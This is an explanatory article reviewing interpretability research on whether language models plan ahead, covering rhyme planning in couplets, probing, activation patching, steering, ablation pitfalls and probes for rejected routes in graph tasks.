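A rhyming couplet is a pair of lines whose last words rhyme. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The second line's first word, "and", would suit almost any rhyme, so a first-token shortcut is unlikely to explain why a probe at the line break can predict "night".

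An input shortcut is much more likely. The first line ends in "fright", which limits the rhyme to "night", "light" and other words with the same sound. The line break comes after "fright", so attention can copy the sound into the hidden state at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* calls this "passive attention accumulation" and notes that the model may never use the copied information when it generates the second line.

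### The carrot and the rabbit

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke the model's activations down into features and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed as well as its end.

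They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at one position at a time, which changed the last word only when done at the line break. Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that adding a planned word made the line end in that word in 70% of cases across 25 poems, but that the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku and the tools used to study it are proprietary, so later work has turned to open models.

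### Where probes find the rhyme

For *Where's the Plan?*, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets. They removed the second lines and had each open model write its own second line. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model had written, and tested them on the other 200. Each probe read one layer at one position, either the first line's last word, the line break or a position in the second line.

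In Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes at the last word and the line break did far better than probes in the second line, even though the second line is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the largest gap at any layer between accuracy at the line break and at the first generated token grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. The interval for this gap included zero in Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but not in the largest model of each family.

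This trend could mean that planning emerges with scale, or only that larger models copy the rhyme sound to the line break more reliably. The sound alone can produce a high score on top-5 accuracy, one of the measures used. This measure counts a prediction as correct if the model's word is among the probe's five top-ranked words. If a model completed every "-ight" couplet with one of the same five words, a probe that detected only the sound could score 100% on those couplets. The researchers compared probe scores across positions but not with those of a predictor that uses only the first line's last word, so the scores don't show whether the line break contains anything more specific than a sound.

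They did compare the couplets with ordinary text, in the experiment described earlier where probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a word-frequency baseline. That experiment used 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied documents, and the result held at every layer of all three models. With about 21,000 test tokens, the margin of error was only half a percentage point, so even a small advantage would have shown up. In the couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better.

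Hidden states therefore don't generally reveal words that far ahead, so the result for couplets must depend on something specific to them. The control doesn't show whether that is a plan, because the first line of a couplet indicates the sound of the target word, while the eighth token of an ordinary passage could be almost anything. A stricter control would use the same first lines but ask for a second line that doesn't rhyme. If a probe could recover the first line's sound from the line break just as easily, the model would be copying the sound whether or not it needed a rhyme.

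### Replacing one hidden state

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. For couplets, it works like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear".
2. Run the model on the "fear" prompt and store the hidden state at one layer and position, for example at the line break in layer 33.
3. Run the model on the "fright" prompt, but overwrite the state at that layer and position with the stored one. The model computes the higher layers and later positions as usual, so the change can spread to them.
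4. Let the model finish the second line, and check whether it now rhymes with "fear".

In one successful case, the researchers patched the last word in an early layer, and the model completed "and hoped that" with "someone would appear". They used five pairs of prompts and sampled 20 completions of each at every layer. Both prompts in a pair supplied the same three opening words for the second line, so those words could not indicate the rhyme.

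In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and its effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of completions took the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word changed the rhyme, but patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, even though probe scores at the line break were high.

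The researchers also replaced the states at all layers of one position at once. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared, in percent.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Of the 14 models they tested, only Gemma-3-27B showed a large effect at the line break. The next highest figure was 7%, in three Qwen3 models. One of the three was the smallest model. Even patching the last word produced the new rhyme only 1% of the time in that model, so some of these rhymes were probably accidental.

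Unlike one of the interventions by Han and colleagues, patching passes a positive control here. The high figures for the last word show that it can change the rhyme in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so the missing effect at the line break isn't a fault of the method. Replacing the last word's state with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, produced the new rhyme at most occasionally, so disrupting the model is not enough to produce it. Differences in tokenization don't explain the result either. Gemma-3 treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens while the other families combine them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models do this too and showed no effect at the line break.

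The main weakness is the small number of prompts, since completions of the same prompt tend to be alike. At layer 33, the success rate of individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole pairs to calculate the interval, but an interval based on five pairs is rough. Choosing the best of 62 layers also tends to bias the peak upward.

A second experiment further supports the contrast between models. Instead of replacing a state, the researchers steered it by adding a fixed vector, the average difference between hidden states for two rhyme sounds. Over ten sounds, steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B gave the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of cases. Steering had no clear effect in the other two large models.

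Jacopin found no sign of a rhyme plan at the line break in open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the whole line-break state at every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline. In another test, Jacopin amplified a feature for a rhyming word at the line break and let the model write the whole line. The word appeared as the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. The state at the line break affected the output by controlling the next token. Jacopin regards this as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not as a refutation, since these models are far smaller than Haiku.

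### Five heads that carry the sound

The patching study also examined attention heads in Gemma-3-27B to find out how the rhyme reaches the line break. Attention heads work in parallel within each layer, and each one gives every earlier position a weight that determines how much it reads from there. The study ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how much weight they gave the first line's last word when processing the line break. The top three gave that word weights between 0.95 and 0.99, so they read almost nothing else.

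Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads barely changed the rhyme. Replacing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions, compared with 63% when replacing the whole state.

A stricter test isolated the route from the last word to the line break. The researchers ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's state replaced and stored the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break. They then ran the original "fright" prompt and inserted only those stored outputs. This gave the new rhyme in 57% of completions, or 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. With five prompt pairs, the uncertainty range around that 90% includes 100%. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did the outputs of the feed-forward networks at the line break.

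The five heads copy the rhyme sound from the last word to the line break, and this copying could mislead a probe. In Gemma-3-27B, the copy also influences the rhyme. This shows where the model gets the sound, but not whether it has already chosen a word. The patching results would be the same if the model used the copy only when it was about to write the rhyme. Researchers have to examine the words between the line break and the rhyme to determine whether the model plans.

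### The words that lead up to the rhyme

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for much the same two effects that Hanna and Ameisen require. Both studies call the effect on the later word "forward planning" and the effect on the words leading up to it "backward planning".

For each pair of rhyme sounds, they averaged the hidden states of 85 first lines with each sound. They then added the difference to a single position of a new prompt:

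$$h' = h + 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}}).$$

$\bar h_{\text{new}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{old}}$ are the two averages, and the factor of 1.5 makes the effect more consistent. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

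To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the first line and the last word, and had the model supply a new last word. Without the first line, only the rest of the second line could suggest the rhyme sound. Every model supplied a word with the original sound more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a new sound, the models supplied that sound about as often as they supplied the original sound for normal lines. Maar and colleagues conclude from these results that implicit planning is universal and begins in models with 1 billion parameters.

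The steering result only weakly supports that conclusion. Shifting the last word's state from "-ick" to "-ain" is much like changing the prompt, and a model that chose its rhyme only at the last moment would respond the same way. The test without the first line is better evidence, but it doesn't show how early the rhyme starts to matter. One line steered towards "-ight" read "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" make "light" a likely ending, but the model may have chosen that word only after "above".

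Maar and colleagues also found evidence of a late influence inside Gemma2 9B. In four couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. These heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected the next word only towards the end of the second line.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar pattern in Qwen-3 models when they used 985 first lines of couplets and traced the features that led to each rhyming word. In the larger models, features that signal that a line is about to end became active late in the second line. These features made the model attend to the end of the first line and bring the rhyme sound forward. In "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", for instance, the model picked up the "-ayed" sound of "stayed" about halfway through the line.

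Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another couplet. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, a substantial effect given that the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed only 60% of the time. They count this as forward planning.

Their test for backward planning was negative. They removed the last word from two versions of the second line, the original and one written under steering, and had the model complete both with the steering still on. If the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line than after the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both.

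This result may be compatible with the one from Maar and colleagues. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, so the model could get the rhyme from those without using the words leading up to it. When Maar and colleagues removed the first line, even a slight hint in the remaining words could raise the score. The words in the middle of a line may well favour the rhyme a little, even if the model doesn't depend on them.

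There is better evidence for planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, Qwen-3 14B had an active feature for a specific word shortly before it wrote that word. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features in ordinary stories, the models often wrote the word, and the larger models more often built a suitable phrase around it.

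Maar and colleagues also steered models' answers to questions from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a". In all 23 models, the share of "an" fell and the share of "a" rose before the noun appeared. This suggests that even small models can choose an article to fit a later noun. But "a" is the more common article, and the smallest Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's test always wrote it, so models are easier to steer in this direction.

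### Similar behavior, different verdicts

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* sets a stricter standard. The model must have a feature that promotes a specific future word, and suppressing that feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the future word, and remove the future word from the text. If the feature matters only just before the word appears, the case counts as improvising. If the word already occurs in the prompt, or suppression turns the output into nonsense, the case counts as "can't say".

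Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers looked for planning features at each step before "habit" and found none. Features for "habit" influenced the output only at the end, where they combined with features for the sound and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. On 60 short Python tasks that it could solve, the procedure found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and neither in the rest. In one task, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. It first wrote "digits" and then called a sorting function. When the researchers suppressed features for "sort" before "digits", the model began with "max" and never sorted the list. The plan covered only the few tokens needed to call the function, far less than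 a line of verse.

The procedure could miss a plan for a rhyme in two ways. It tests for a specific word, so a model that had planned only the sound would fail the first requirement. It also examines only feed-forward network outputs, whereas in Gemma-3-27B attention heads carried the rhyme to the line break.

| Work | Evidence it requires for planning | Result on couplets |
|---|---|---|
| *Where's the Plan?* | Replacing a state redirects the rhyme, with a focus on the line break | Line break used only in Gemma-3-27B, out of 14 models |
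| Maar and colleagues | Steering the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the words before the rhyme lead up to it | Planning in all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes both the later word and a context that fits it | Forward planning in larger Qwen-3 models, little backward planning |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Suppressing features for a future word changes the next token and later ones, and removes the word | Improvisation in Gemma-2-2B |

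Both studies that compared the first line's last word with the line break found that Qwen models responded at the last word but hardly at all at the line break, whereas Gemma-3-27B responded at both. They interpret the Qwen result differently. Maar and colleagues count the last word as a possible site for a plan, so they conclude that Qwen3 plans. *Where's the Plan?* concludes that Qwen3 only conditions on the rhyme word while it writes. The disagreement is about which position can hold a plan, so more patching at the same positions won't resolve it.

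Position doesn't seem to help in judging planning, because a model can read a sound from either the last word or the line break without having chosen a rhyme. Checking whether earlier words adapt to the rhyme is more informative. Hanna and Ameisen disagree with Maar and colleagues about what Qwen-3 models do in this respect, and running both tests on the same couplets could show whether the difference comes from the tests. Haiku and Gemma-2-2B, however, may really have written their second lines in different ways, since they differ greatly in size and training.

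### What an ablation leaves behind

Verdicts of improvisation rest partly on suppressing a feature and finding no early effect. *Refit the Probe* gives a reason to be cautious about such results. The experiments used mostly small models trained on simple tasks, such as tracking whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. A common test in this area is to ablate the direction a probe uses, which means removing that component from the hidden state:

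$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w.$$

Here $w$ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1. Researchers tend to interpret a large drop in accuracy as a sign that the model needs the information, and no drop as a sign that it doesn't. Both interpretations assume that the ablation removed the information.

To check this, *Refit the Probe* trained a new probe on the altered states. In one model, the original probe had an accuracy of 0.987 and the new one 0.988. In 58 of 60 runs, removing one direction left the new probe's accuracy within 0.02 of the original.

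Suppose a hidden state stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves $(0, y)$, so a new probe can still read the value from the second. If the model uses the first copy, its accuracy collapses even though the value is still present, but if it uses the second, its accuracy doesn't change even though the model depends on the value.

A more thorough method removes one direction, trains a new probe, removes that probe's direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then removes all these directions at once while the model runs, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. On two of the three main tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78 to 98% of their accuracy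 above chance in nine of ten cases, while removing random directions eliminated no more than 4%. The information that had seemed unnecessary was in a part of the state that the models depended on.

The method worked less well on the third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Even after removing 100 directions from states of 128 numbers, probes could still partly read the depth. Removing 100 random directions also did serious damage, so the researchers compared sets of 32 instead.

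For rhymes, this weakens the evidence for improvisation more than the evidence for planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* suppresses clusters of about 50 features at a time. This is better than removing one direction, but the remaining features may still represent the planned word. Training a new probe after the suppression would show whether they do.

Activation patching avoids this problem at the position it targets because it replaces the whole state, including directions that no probe has found. But other positions still contain the information. When the state at the line break is patched to encode "fear" and the last word is still "fright", Qwen3-32B rhymes with "fright". So the copy at the line break has little influence while the original at the last word is available, but the model might still use the copy if the original were unavailable.

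The positive result for Gemma-3-27B has a different weakness. A prompt with "fright" at the last word and "fear" at the line break never occurs naturally, and *Where's the Plan?* acknowledges that the state at the line break might influence the rhyme only when researchers insert it artificially. Two other results make this explanation less likely. Patching the last word had much less effect above layer 30, which suggests that the model had already moved the sound elsewhere. Patching the words after the line break had no effect, so the sound most plausibly moved to the line break.

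Even the more thorough kind of ablation removes only what a linear probe can detect. In one run on the bit-string task, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 0.514, barely above chance (0.5), yet the model performed as well as before. The model may have stored the answer in a form that no linear probe could detect, or it may not have needed the answer at that layer.

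## Routes the model could have taken but did not

Tests of rhyme planning look for a word the model later writes. A model that plans by comparing options should also represent some it rejects, and these never appear in the output. If a model in a maze turns left, the next token is "left", which doesn't name any of the stops on the right-hand route. A probe that recovers those stops from the hidden state before the turn therefore seems safe from the first-token shortcut.

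The hidden state contains scores for every possible next token, including tokens that begin other routes. In *Spectral Journey* (2025), transformers learned to write shortest paths through graphs. When they failed, they had usually given some probability to several paths that were almost as short. So a probe could detect the start of a route the model did not write from the score of the second-ranked token.

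The same problem arises with text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tracked how GPT-3.5's chances of reaching different answers changed with each new token, and found that a single token could suddenly make one answer much more likely. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Bigelow and colleagues) used linear probes to predict the distribution of possible outcomes. Just before a token that settles the answer, the next-token probabilities already reveal much of this distribution, so a probe there would have to predict it better than they do.

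### Summarising a prompt in eight bits

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked for unused routes without training a probe to predict them. The codes they used, mentioned earlier, come from a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network with three parts. An encoder turns a block of hidden states into a vector $r$. A codebook holds a fixed number of learned vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, and the block's code is the number of the closest one:

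$$k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert r - e_k \rVert^2 .$$

A decoder then reconstructs the original block from that codebook vector alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error and favors the use of many different codes. It uses no labels, so the encoder can't learn to pick out the later output.

The researchers estimated mutual information from how often each prompt code $a$ occurred with each code $b$ for some part of the output:

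$$I(Z_A;Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} .$$

If two codes occur together only as often as expected by chance, the fraction is 1 and their term is zero. When the researchers constructed sets of hidden states that shared known amounts of information, the estimates came out in the right order.

In the shorter of two path-finding tasks, the VQ-VAE replaced the roughly 590,000 numbers in a prompt's hidden states with one of 256 codes, or 8 bits. The reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original, so the codes lost most of the detail.

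### Grammar and paths

The researchers trained models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small on artificial tasks, including a grammar task in which the models continued sequences generated by a fixed set of rules. The prompt's code had the most information about the hidden state that produced the next token. By the tenth token after that, the normalised estimate of the information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value.

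In the path-finding tasks, the prompt listed the connections of a graph in random order, and the model had to write a route from node 1 to node 2. The prompt's code had more information about the second intermediate node (5 in the route "1 9 5 2") than about the first. A first-token shortcut would produce the opposite pattern. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

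*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives causal evidence for this strategy in a smaller model, a six-layer transformer that found paths in trees with 99.7% accuracy. The model copied the goal to the last position of the prompt and then climbed one level of the tree per layer. To test this account, the researchers swapped an attention head's output between trees that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. The swaps hardly affected performance for paths of up to five steps.

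Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked for unused routes by building graphs with two correct routes and a decoy of the same length that led somewhere other than the goal. The routes shared no intermediate nodes. For problems the model solved, they measured how much information the prompt code held about the correct route the model hadn't written, and divided that by how much it held about the decoy. They compared models trained only on the next token with models trained on several tokens ahead.

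| Length of route | Training | Unused correct route ÷ decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the models preserve information about valid continuations they don't use. The ratio doesn't show how much information that is, since a ratio of 7.6 could mean 0.76 bits against 0.1 or 0.0076 bits against 0.001. The lower ratios for longer routes are also hard to interpret because the researchers used one code for the whole route in the short task but averaged over individual nodes in the long one.

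A simpler explanation is that the code records the goal's neighbours. The goal, node 2, has exactly two neighbours in these graphs, one on each correct route. A code that recorded only those neighbours would contain information about both correct routes and hardly any about the decoy. A model that searched backwards from the goal would also find both correct routes before settling on one, even if it never compared them as alternatives. A decoy that reached the goal but had no connection to the start would be a stricter test.

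### A target that is too easy or too hard

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the grammar task. The probes clearly beat random guessing only for the next token, and the researchers found the results too unclear to interpret. In an appendix, they explain one reason probe scores can mislead.

Suppose $X$ takes each of the values 1 to 10 equally often. One target, $Y_1$, is always 0. The other, $Y_2$, equals $X$ half the time and is 0 otherwise. A probe given $X$ predicts $Y_1$ with 100% accuracy and $Y_2$ with only 50%. But $X$ contains no information about $Y_1$ and 1.66 bits about $Y_2$, so raw accuracy would rank the two targets in the wrong order.

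Subtracting a majority baseline doesn't solve the problem. Always answering 0 is right every time for $Y_1$ and half the time for $Y_2$, so the probe's gain is zero for both. Scoring in bits gives the correct gain for $Y_2$ of 1.66 bits, because knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty from 2.66 bits to 1 bit. The example is therefore an argument against scoring probes by accuracy, but it doesn't apply to probes scored by the probability they give to the right label.

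Codes also do not protect against shortcuts in the data. In the two-language example, a code that recorded only the language would still share 1 bit of information with the answer.

### A preregistered probe that lost to simple text features

In *Before the Choice*, a November 2026 preprint, Sion tested more directly for a rejected route. Each prompt described a graph in which two actions, A and B, led along separate branches to rewards, and the model had to answer with the letter of the better action. Three models chose too poorly to be worth testing, so Sion used Google's Gemma-4-31B, which correctly answered all 60 of the simpler problems and 48 of 60 harder ones.

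The original target was the last state on the branch the model rejected. But in 300 pilot problems, this state always had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could have found it by looking for the smallest number. Sion replaced it with the second state on the rejected branch, in graphs where each branch had three intermediate states.

The probe took the hidden state just before the answer and picked one of the six intermediate states. It did this by comparing the hidden state with a fixed vector for each state's label, computed without the prompt. The problems came in pairs that had the same best action but differed in the rejected branch. A pair counted as correct only if the probe picked the right state for both problems. Independent guesses would succeed on $1/6 \times 1/6 = 1/36$ of pairs, or about 0.028.

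Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance and opened the test data once. The probe had to beat each of four baselines by a margin whose 95% interval excluded zero. The test used 293 pairs from 200 families, each consisting of a graph and its variants.

| Predictor | Share of pairs with both states right |
|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.020 |
| Seven text features plus the model's choice | 0.195 |
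| Probe trained on shuffled targets (best of three) | 0.020 |
| Elimination after identifying four other states | about 0.020 |
| Probe on averaged word vectors of the prompt | 0.000 |

The probe beat only the last baseline. The best baseline used no hidden states and didn't trace any path, but it isn't strictly text-only because it also received the model's choice. Its score of 0.195 would have looked like strong evidence of access to the rejected route if compared only with chance.

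The probe seems to have failed because it used fixed label vectors, so its failure doesn't show that the hidden state lacked the information. Sion later found that the same kind of probe couldn't even identify states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. Simple linear probes, by contrast, recovered the model's choice almost perfectly.

### Reconstruction by elimination

In the next experiments, Sion replaced the fixed vectors with the hidden states the model computed while processing each label in the prompt. The best probe then identified the correct state on the rejected branch for both members of about 69% of pairs. However, the probe could have reached that score just by identifying the chosen route.

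The graph has only two states at the second step, one on each branch. A decoder that knows both labels and can tell which one belongs to the chosen branch can infer the rejected one by elimination. For example, if the labels are K and M and the hidden state shows that the model will go to K, the decoder can answer M without any information about the rejected route.

Sion built a control that predicted the chosen state and output the other one. It was right in both members of 81.8% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for the probe trained directly on the rejected state. The direct probe may still have used information about the rejected branch, but its score isn't evidence that it did. More data wouldn't settle this, because the chosen state determines the target in every problem.

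The path-finding graphs of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues are much less open to this shortcut. Knowing that the model will write "1 9 5 2" rules out nodes 9 and 5 for the other route, but more than twenty labels remain. It also rules out the same nodes for the decoy, so elimination can't easily explain why the ratios exceed 1.

### Two worlds with the same choice

Sion then redesigned the task so that the chosen route no longer determined the probe's target. On the rejected branch, the path now splits towards two states, K and M. One leads to a reward and the other to a dead end of equal length. The target is whichever state leads to the reward. Each problem has a matched version in which K and M swap roles, while the chosen branch and the model's answer stay the same.

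The vectors for K and M also have to stay the same, because the probe receives them as input. Sion put the rules that differ after the places where the model reads these labels. Since the model can attend only to earlier text, the hidden states at the labels can't reflect the later rules. Sion checked that these states were bit-for-bit identical in 1,000 pairs.

It follows that a decoder restricted to the choice and the candidate vectors can't exceed 50% accuracy. Its inputs are the same in both worlds, so if it answers K in one, it answers K in the other and is wrong in one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help. If the decoder answers K with probability $q$ in both worlds, its expected accuracy is

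$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[q + (1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Any score reliably above 50% must come from the hidden state before the answer. The model gives the same letter in both worlds, so this design also holds the first token constant without forcing an opening. But the two prompts differ in their rules, so a score above 50% wouldn't establish planning. The hidden state might reflect the text of those rules, or the model might have worked backwards from the reward.

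In early versions of the graphs, the number of times a label appeared in the prompt revealed which state led to the reward. Sion then lengthened the dead ends to even out the counts.

### Chance when two predictions must both be right

Sion initially used 25% as the chance that a decoder choosing between K and M is right in both worlds, but this figure assumes that the two guesses are independent. The table shows three ways to guess without information about which state is correct.

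| Way of guessing | Both right | One right | Neither right | Accuracy per world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both worlds | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Independent coin tosses | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Opposite answers in random order | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In general, if the decoder is right half the time in each world, the chance that it is right in both is

$$P(\text{both right}) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \mathrm{Cov}(c_1, c_2),$$

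where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The covariance can be anywhere from −1/4 to 1/4, so chance ranges from 0 to 50%. A probe might give opposite answers because the hidden state reflects the change in the rules, even though the probe hasn't learned which version goes with which answer.

In simulations of this kind of guessing, the 25% rule indicated an effect in every dataset. Before collecting the hidden states, Sion switched to accuracy per world, for which chance is 50% in all three cases. The new test averages the results within each family, subtracts 50%, and randomly flips the signs of the differences many times to show how large the overall average could be by chance. In simulations with no real effect, this test gave false positives 2.2 to 2.5% of the time, in line with its threshold of 2.5%.

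### The result of the repaired test

In the first run of the redesigned task, the probe's accuracy on the rejected branch was 47.9%. But the probe failed a positive control, which required it to identify the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates with at least 80% accuracy. It scored 39.9%, so Sion treated the run as inconclusive.

Sion then enlarged the dataset to 1,000 families and chose the layer by its performance on the positive control, so the choice did not depend on the target. The results below are from 200 new families, not all of which had usable examples.

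| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch, from twelve | 88.6% | 85.5 to 91.5 |
| Continuation of the chosen branch | 75.6% | 72.0 to 79.5 |
| Continuation of the rejected branch, identical candidate vectors | 52.1% | 48.0 to 55.7 |
| Continuation of the rejected branch, candidate vectors free to differ | 70.3% | 64.8 to 75.8 |

The third row is the repaired test, which includes 141 families. Luck alone would produce a result at least this good about 18% of the time (p = 0.18). In the fourth row, the differing rules came before the labels, so the model could use them when it read the labels. Decoders that used only the candidate vectors and the choice stayed near 50% on these problems too, so the probe seems to have combined the candidate vectors with the hidden state before the answer.

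The null result is evidence against a strong signal, because if this probe could read the rejected continuation as easily as the chosen one, its accuracy should have been far above 55.7%, the top of the interval. A weak signal remains possible. Sion calculated that a new test with 600 families would have only about a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of two percentage points, and decided not to run it. The repaired test is therefore exploratory and has not been confirmed on sealed data.

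Like planted signals, the positive controls show that the probe can find certain kinds of information, in this case about the chosen branch. The model might encode the rejected branch differently, so the probe could miss it. The test also covered only one position, one layer and one model, and it excluded the roughly 27% of problems that the model got wrong.

Even if the hidden state contained no information about the rejected continuation, the model could still have evaluated both branches. To choose between A and B, it has to determine which reward is higher, and it doesn't need to retain the intermediate stops once it has computed where each branch ends. In the original task, linear probes recovered the difference between the rewards well, with a score of about 0.93, which is consistent with the model having compared both routes.

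This may also explain why Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found traces of unused routes when Sion didn't. Their models had to write out a route node by node, and either of two routes was correct, so the intermediate nodes of both were useful. Gemma only had to answer with a letter, and the branch it rejected was the worse one. Their codes also summarised every position in the prompt, whereas Sion's test was designed to isolate what the last position adds. If Gemma keeps details of the rejected route at earlier positions, the method used by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues could find them, but Sion's could not.
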